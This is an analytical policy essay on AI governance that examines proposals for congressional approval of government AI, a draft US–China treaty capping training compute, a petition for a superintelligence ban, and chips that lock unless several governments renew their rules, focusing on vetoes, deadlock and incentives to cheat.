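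O'Keefe accepts that it is reasonable to worry that a gridlocked, polarized Congress could cripple the government, but he thinks automating the executive branch without stronger congressional oversight would be disastrous. He points out that early Congresses set the number of troops and even their daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases. To help Congress judge AI systems, he would create a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staff and some shared nonpartisan experts.

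The office would better inform Congress without requiring it to vote. A committee chair could leave a bill off the agenda, and 41 senators can usually block one with a filibuster. Suppose the FBI builds a tool that finds kidnapped children faster, and both parties' experts consider it safe. A bill to allow it could still fail because senators are fighting over the budget, even if nobody identifies a problem with the tool. O'Keefe himself doubts that the new office would "wake Congress from its current slumber".

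A guaranteed vote would answer the objection better. Congress could promise to vote on each proposal within, say, 90 days and without a filibuster, and the ban would stay if the vote failed. The SANDBOX Act includes a similar fast track for repealing regulations. The main weakness of O'Keefe's plan is that it proposes neither a deadline nor a fast track.

Still, "crippling" is probably too strong if Congress keeps the protected list short. Investigators and prosecutors could keep working as they do now, with help from narrow AI tools. The government would lose the improvements that more general systems might bring, and that loss would grow as the systems got better.

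### The draft treaty's limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe.

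The treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, so the cap is lower than what companies have already used. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, but it would also restrict research into more efficient training and require larger groups of chips to be moved to monitored sites.

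### Who can raise or lower a threshold

An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for the Council's decisions, and "if consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted". The Council appoints a Director-General to lead a Coalition Technical Body, which handles the details. Other countries that join can recommend amendments but cannot vote on them.

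| Change | Who can make it | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a threshold | The Director-General alone, if inaction poses a security risk | It ends after 30 days and the old threshold returns |
| Ordinary change to a threshold | The technical body | Either country can veto it |
| Exemption for an activity such as medical AI | The technical body | Either country can veto it |
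| Change to the treaty's purposes or governance | The Council, by consensus | Nothing changes |

These rules are the same whether the change raises a threshold or lowers it.

It is less clear what happens to an ordinary change if one country stays silent. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that the Council must approve them. Article XIV lets the body change details subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that changes take effect unless vetoed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) fits the second reading, since it describes a body that updates the thresholds and Council members who can veto its decisions. If that is right, the cap could rise because a government wasn't paying attention and didn't veto the change.

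A deadlock also keeps the old threshold in place when new evidence shows it is too high. Suppose researchers discover a much more efficient way to train models, and on 1 March the Director-General cuts the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³. If China approves the cut and the United States doesn't, the threshold goes back to 10²⁴ on 31 March. The draft has no rule on whether the Director-General can then impose the same cut again.

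A fixed cap on computing gets looser as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued during a two-year deadlock, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve by the end what took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. The limits on research are meant to prevent this, but if they failed, the country that wanted looser limits would gain by stalling.

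### Disputes over cheating

A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. It can then ask the Council to rule or to order a surprise inspection. Either decision appears to need consensus, and the draft doesn't stop an accused Council member from voting. The Council could therefore decide a case against Brazil, but the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

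The limits stay in place if the Council deadlocks over changing a threshold, but Article XII lets a country act alone during a deadlock if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The country should normally start with measures such as sanctions, but as a last resort it may use cyberattacks or military strikes. The Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters cheating, and that no treaty can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires.

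### A ban with no named judge

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work, but the treaty's articles on amendment and duration don't include these conditions. The United States and China could therefore agree to lift the limits before the conditions were met, and either country could refuse to lift the limits afterwards.

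The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that is "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement does not name anyone to decide whether these conditions have been met. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026.

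The Statement leaves open which scientists count, how many must agree, and whether public support in one country would be enough. It also doesn't require the ban to end when both conditions are met. If a law copied this wording, whoever judged the conditions would largely control how long the ban lasted. Officials who wanted to keep the ban could always find some scientists who disagreed, and a company that wanted to end it could commission a favourable poll.

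In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, suggested that independent experts at an agency like the FDA decide whether a company had shown that its system was safe enough. Ball observed that this would be a licensing system rather than a ban. The proposal would also replace the Statement's condition with a weaker one, since an agency can approve a product when scientists are still divided. Tegmark did not propose anyone to measure public support.

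The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected other defences of the Statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (thezvi). The writer Scott Alexander argues that a general statement can show how many people share a concern before anyone drafts a policy. Tegmark adds that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition, but the proposed ban, unlike a ban on child labour, needs a rule for deciding when to end it.

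In a later version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present the treaty as one way to carry out the Statement. In practice, the treaty would give two governments the decision that the Statement makes depend on scientific and public opinion.

### What persistence protects, and what a veto is worth

The best argument for a ban that persists is that governments can lift it later but may be unable to undo the harm if they lift it too early. Scher and colleagues also note that nobody can reliably predict when a larger training run will produce dangerous abilities, so they prefer a low limit. They argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure, since a government that wants to help its own companies has to persuade the other one.

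But a government can also demand concessions in exchange for its consent. Suppose an exemption for a large medical model is worth 50 to the United States and does China no harm. China can refuse until the United States gives up something it values at up to 50, such as some of its controls on chip exports. If the talks fail, nobody builds the model, even though neither government thinks it is dangerous. These trades can also weaken safety. A government that considers a change dangerous might still accept it if offered a tariff concession it cares about more than the danger.

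A party can also block a change for reasons unrelated to AI. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, either inspector may withhold approval, and the draft doesn't limit the grounds. A dispute over Taiwan could stop such training in both countries, and in France too, because a French company would need approval from the same two inspectors. The dispute over Iran's snapback similarly held up unrelated Security Council appointments.

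Scher and colleagues try to limit these problems by keeping the Council small. If each member has an 80 percent chance of agreeing to a sensible change, and they decide independently, a two-member Council will pass it 64 percent of the time and a five-member Council only 33 percent. But they expect that other powerful states may join, and each would add a veto. Exemptions help more, because the technical body can presume approval for safe categories such as medical technology, which leaves fewer decisions for the two governments to bargain over.

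### When the ban may do more harm than good

Ball thinks a ban on superintelligence would block systems that people want. He expects that by about 2030 AI could have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and greatly sped up science without becoming the threat that Tegmark fears. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* also calls the proposed ban potentially dangerous.

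Ball's other main argument is that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligent system to find out whether it is safe. A ban could therefore prevent the research needed to lift it, or leave that research to a government-approved monopoly, which might be dangerous too.

The treaty partly addresses this. The technical body could authorize training above the cap for safety evaluations, unless the United States or China objected, and researchers could keep studying existing models. But findings from weaker models may not apply to superintelligence, so scientists might never reach the consensus that the Statement requires. Scher and colleagues reply to the concern about monopoly that, without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company would end up controlling the technology.

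They accept that a halt would sacrifice useful AI, give governments more power to monitor people, and end the United States' lead. They also say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

The disagreement depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. Ball said 0.01 percent in the debate, but later wrote that he made up the figure on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously. Suppose each year of a ban forgoes 2 units of benefit, extinction would destroy 1,000 units, and the ban would eventually remove the whole risk. A 10 percent risk is then an expected loss of 100 units, which would justify 50 years of waiting, while a 0.01 percent risk is an expected loss of 0.1 units, which would justify about 18 days.

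When every party can veto lifting a ban, the most worried party decides how long it lasts. If the United States put the risk at 1 percent and China put it at 10 percent, the United States would want to end the ban after five years at most, but China could keep it in place for 50. The longer ban would be good protection if China's estimate is right, but it would mean giving up a great deal if the estimate is wrong.

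### Evasion and withdrawal

A government that can't get a ban lifted may start to ignore it. Suppose a country would gain 20 from a secret training run and lose 100 if caught. Inspectors can deter the run if they have more than a 20 percent chance of finding it. If years of refused requests and growing commercial demand raise the gain to 50, they need more than a 50 percent chance, so inspections that worked when the treaty began might no longer be enough.

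The exemptions would be the easiest way around the ban in O'Keefe's plan. An agency could describe a system in daily use as a test, or a general model as a narrow one. O'Keefe thinks careful drafting can keep the testing exemption from becoming a loophole. That may be true at first, but agencies would have more reason to stretch the definitions each year that Congress failed to vote.

The treaty allows a country to withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year, it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other countries may still act against it afterwards if they find evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These terms remove most of the reward for leaving openly, but they give a frustrated government a reason to stay and cheat in secret. A country as powerful as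 the United States or China might also refuse to hand over its chips.

Scher and colleagues concede that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues also mention tougher measures that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each country shut down the other's chips, or they could move important equipment to third countries. The two countries could also require new chips to stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.

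## AI chips that lock unless their rules are renewed

A detailed proposal already exists for the licence scheme that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft treaty. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would make AI chips enforce rules that several governments had signed. If the governments didn't renew the rules in time, the chips would lock or fall back to stricter rules. Nobody has deployed this design.

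Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part report for ARIA, a British government research agency. In the third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out which parties would renew the rules and what would happen if those parties disagreed.

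### How a chip would enforce an agreement

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could block any computation that broke the rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

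One possible rule is a cap on the number of operations used to train a model. Since a large training run uses thousands of chips, each chip needs a count of the operations the others have done. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the report, describes a way to provide this. Each guarantee processor keeps a log, listed by chip, of the operations that could have contributed to its data, and attaches the log to everything it sends. The receiving processor merges that log with its own without counting the same operations twice.

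A developer might still take a partly trained model out of the system and load it again as if it were new data. To slow this down, the chips could wait three months before accepting unexplained data. Reaching 10²⁷ operations by restarting a run capped at 10²⁶ would then take at least 30 months.

The rules expire because the owner of a distant chip can block a signal to switch it off, so the chip is designed to need fresh permission to keep running. Each ruleset lasts for a set time, such as three months, which a clock inside the device tracks. The new ruleset can arrive by any route, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Expiry also stops a state from delaying a stricter ruleset until its rivals have installed theirs.

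### Progress since the proposal

Development has been slower than supporters hoped. In July 2024, the *flexHEGs memo* (2024) said that a consolidated research effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. They estimated that a version built into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary chips in frontier AI development.

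*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) assesses 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. It classes on-chip metering, including flexHEGs, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If the firms started in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

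Companies are building some of the components for commercial reasons. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 graphics processors announced in 2026, encrypts the data moving between its chips, according to VentureBeat. But this doesn't protect against a government that owns the rack and can take it apart. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that commercial chipmakers leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still listed tamper resistance against states as an active area of research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* offers funding to speed up prototypes of flexHEG chips.

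### Renewing the rules with three approvers

In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a small group of major states or blocs, the *approvers*, must all sign any new ruleset. If they can't agree on one, some fraction of them can renew the current rules.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the European Union, and the current rules expire on 31 March. The United States wants a higher training cap, the EU wants a lower one, and China wants no change. No new ruleset can get three signatures, so the outcome depends on how many signatures an extension requires.

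| Signatures required to extend | Refusals that force a lockdown | Who could secretly extend old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | Any one approver |
| 2 | Any two | Any two approvers |
| 3 | Any one | Nobody without the other two |

If renewing the rules takes only one signature, China can keep the present cap for as long as it likes, and the old rules persist by default. If renewal takes signatures from China, the United States and the EU, the old rules expire unless all three sign, so either the United States or the EU can threaten to let every chip lock if it doesn't get the cap it wants.

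A high threshold therefore favours whoever loses least when the chips stop, which isn't always the more cautious party. If the EU depends on the chips for hospitals and the United States has plenty of older chips without the mechanism, the EU may accept a higher cap to avoid a lockdown, as the safety body did in the agenda-setter example. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage, because it could also force the other approvers to accept more safety or share AI's benefits more fairly.

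Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with rulesets that last about a month, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly, and lengthening them as the software matures. But with monthly expiry, a state that can force a lockdown would have 12 chances a year to threaten one, compared with four if the rules lasted three months.

Adding approvers would make abuse harder but agreement slower. Since every new restriction would need every approver's signature, the approver least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could become. As with the proposed bans, the most worried approver would decide when to loosen them.

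The approvers could instead pass new rules by a large majority. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept this unless it had enough votes to block a change, because the others could, for example, slow down a type of chip that only that state uses. If a change needed five of seven votes, a state would need three votes to block it.

### Secretly extending the old rules

Letting a single approver extend the rules prevents blackmail but makes cheating easier. Suppose new tests show that the training cap is too high, and all three approvers sign a lower one. One of them also secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset and loads it onto the chips in one of its data centres. The signature is valid, and the chips cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists. That state can keep doing training that its rivals' chips now block.

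Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension, so that a party can't cheat without an accomplice. But this brings back the threat of a lockdown. If two of three approvers must sign, any two can make demands of the third by threatening to withhold their signatures.

The chips could also issue cryptographically signed reports of which ruleset they are running, and block any return to an older version. These measures work for chips that other countries know about and can check. A government could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre. The other approvers could prevent this by refusing to license the missing chips, but only if that government couldn't license them itself.

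The third remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor, which would number or date every signature and would not produce two that conflicted. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. The processor would presumably need protection at least as strong as that of the AI chips, because a state that could extract the key from its own processor could sign anything.

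### What an expired chip could still do

If a chip locks completely when its rules expire, a deadlock over renewing them stops useful work as well as dangerous work. A *baseline ruleset* would let the chip keep running within limits that no government could tighten later. Petrie and colleagues suggest permitting two kinds of work. Small clusters of chips could run anything, as long as their outside connection was too slow for them to join a larger cluster. Chips could also run workloads that authorities had approved as safe, such as a tested model with its safeguards in place.

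A baseline that let chips keep running existing models after their rules expired would make a lockdown a much weaker threat. Suppose a country gains 100 a year from its AI chips, 80 from running existing models and 20 from developing new ones. It should be willing to give up as much as 100 to prevent a complete lockdown lasting a year, but no more than 20 if the baseline preserves the 80. Aarne and Petrie think that a generous enough baseline could make extensions unnecessary. It could also make majority voting easier to accept, since a state that disliked the new rules could let its old ones expire and operate under the baseline.

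However, they expect major states to refuse to be shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely. An outvoted state would stay at the baseline while the majority kept developing better models, so its loss would grow every year.

The baseline also has a technical problem, because nobody can force owners to fix a flaw in it. If an engineer found a way to join many supposedly small clusters into a large one, an owner could let the rules expire on purpose and use the loophole. A model that authorities had permanently approved could also turn out to be dangerous years later. Petrie and Aarne add that it would be hard to decide how much the baseline should allow. If it allows too much, the agreement controls very little, and if it allows too little, it is almost the same as a lockdown. They and their colleagues don't expect early versions of the chips to include a baseline.

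*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also criticises complete shutdowns as too drastic and proposes hardware that can slow AI work by degrees. A slower chip might be a simpler fallback, since it wouldn't have to distinguish safe work from dangerous work. But a developer with enough slow chips could still train a powerful model.

### The case for a veto over the whole industry

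Aarne and Petrie also consider using the lockdown deliberately. If any approver can stop the chips by refusing to renew their rules, AI development continues only while every major power consents. They say this could be justified because the technology might threaten everyone's survival. It would be most practical if the veto applied only to chips used for research, while chips running critical services fell back to a baseline.

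The argument is strongest for governments that have little influence over foreign AI companies but would suffer from those companies' mistakes. The veto would give these governments a real say only if they were approvers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's place. As with the draft treaty, an approver could also use its veto as leverage in unrelated disputes.

Governments that mainly want to loosen rules over time could use what Aarne and Petrie call a *ratchet*. The chips would start with strict rules that never expired, and owners would install only the updates they wanted, usually the ones that allowed them to do more. A deadlock would leave the strict rules in place, and nobody could threaten to shut down the chips. But governments couldn't tighten the rules if new evidence showed they were too loose. Aarne and Petrie think this approach might make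 sense after a serious AI accident, when governments agreed that the danger was real but didn't know how large it was.

### Whether states would keep to the agreement

These renewal rules only matter if states stay in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two rival states. If both keep to the agreement, each gets 1. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement when it finds out, and they race to build the most powerful AI. The race ends in a catastrophe with probability *p*, which leaves both with 0. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser gets 0. If the first state to cheat wins with probability *q*, it should keep to the agreement as long as

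*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that a race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Under these assumptions, a state should cheat only if it thinks moving first would give it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. The table below shows how this threshold changes with the assumptions.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Risk of catastrophe (*p*) | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
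|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

If states detect cheating quickly, the first to cheat gains little and *q* stays close to 50 percent, which is below every threshold in the table. If the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/*W*, cheating doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win any race that avoids catastrophe. When *W* is 1.5, that happens at a risk of one in three. (The paper gives this limit as 1/*W*, which doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

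The 10 percent figure is based loosely on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie doubled that 5 percent because a race without coordination would be more dangerous and could lead to a major war. Their value for *W* is harder to defend. They say it could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that values every additional gain equally. At 2.5, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile even at 50-50 odds.

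Aarne and Petrie also assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, although they concede that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 74 percent to 68 percent, making the agreement somewhat less stable. They acknowledge that the model also leaves out minor cheating, such as refusing one inspection, and the possibility that a state with a large lead could slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety. This second possibility would make cheating more attractive than it is in the model.

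A state that is ahead has less reason to join the agreement. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning a race and values winning at 1.5, it should join only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 17 percent. The state that is behind could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

### A state that has unlocked its own chips

The model has no approvers or expiry dates, so it leaves out an important way to exploit this design, which Aarne and Petrie themselves describe. A state might secretly bypass the controls on its own chips and then refuse to renew the rules for everyone else's.

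A state that has unlocked most of its chips can benefit from a lockdown. Suppose an honest state would lose 50 units of value if its chips locked. It might threaten a lockdown, but carrying out the threat would hurt it badly. A state with mostly unlocked chips might lose only 5 and gain 30 from the halt to its rivals' work. It would be 25 better off if the talks failed, so it should reject any offer worth less than that. It can stall until the rules expire, and the other approvers may not be able to tell it from an honest state bargaining hard.

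If an extension requires all three signatures, a state can lock its rivals' chips by refusing to sign. If it requires two, one rival must also refuse, and if it requires only one, either rival can keep the chips running by signing.

But even the lowest threshold would only keep the rivals' chips running under the old rules. Any change to those rules would still need the cheating state's signature, so that state could veto both an update that fixed the flaw it was using and a looser ruleset that would let its rivals catch up. A baseline ruleset has a similar weakness, because the rivals could run their existing models but not compete at the frontier.

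Allowing two of the three approving states to pass new rules would let the rivals release their own chips, but it would also let any two states impose rules on an honest third. They could try to limit this power to cases of proven cheating, but a chip can't verify such proof, so in practice any two could use the power by declaring the third a cheat.

Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of being left behind in this way could make enforced rulesets unacceptable to many key states. An alternative is to use chips that report their activity without blocking any of it. If one state caught another cheating, it could drop its own limits immediately, whereas under enforced rules it would first have to find a way to unlock its chips. That delay could give the cheating state a much larger lead. If the delay raised that state's chance of winning to 85 percent, cheating would be worth about 1.15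 under Aarne and Petrie's main assumptions, compared with 1 for keeping to the agreement.

For this reason, they judge that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the original risks. But if it collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

The danger also depends on how a state bypasses the controls. Opening enclosures one at a time is slow, and inspectors may notice. A software flaw could unlock a huge number of chips almost at once. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Every circuit would stop an essential operation unless it had recently received a valid licence, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an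 Nvidia H100.

Petrie's main concern, however, is a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend. He treats a government with physical access to the chips as a harder case, partly because it may have helped design or manufacture them. In an international agreement, the approvers would be such governments.

Ansari argues that governments should settle for hardware that reveals tampering, since they can't expect hardware to be completely tamper-proof. That would suit an agreement based on reporting, in which other states respond when they catch one cheating. But revealing tampering wouldn't keep an expired chip locked, because a government that no longer cared about being caught could open the enclosure and go on using the chip.
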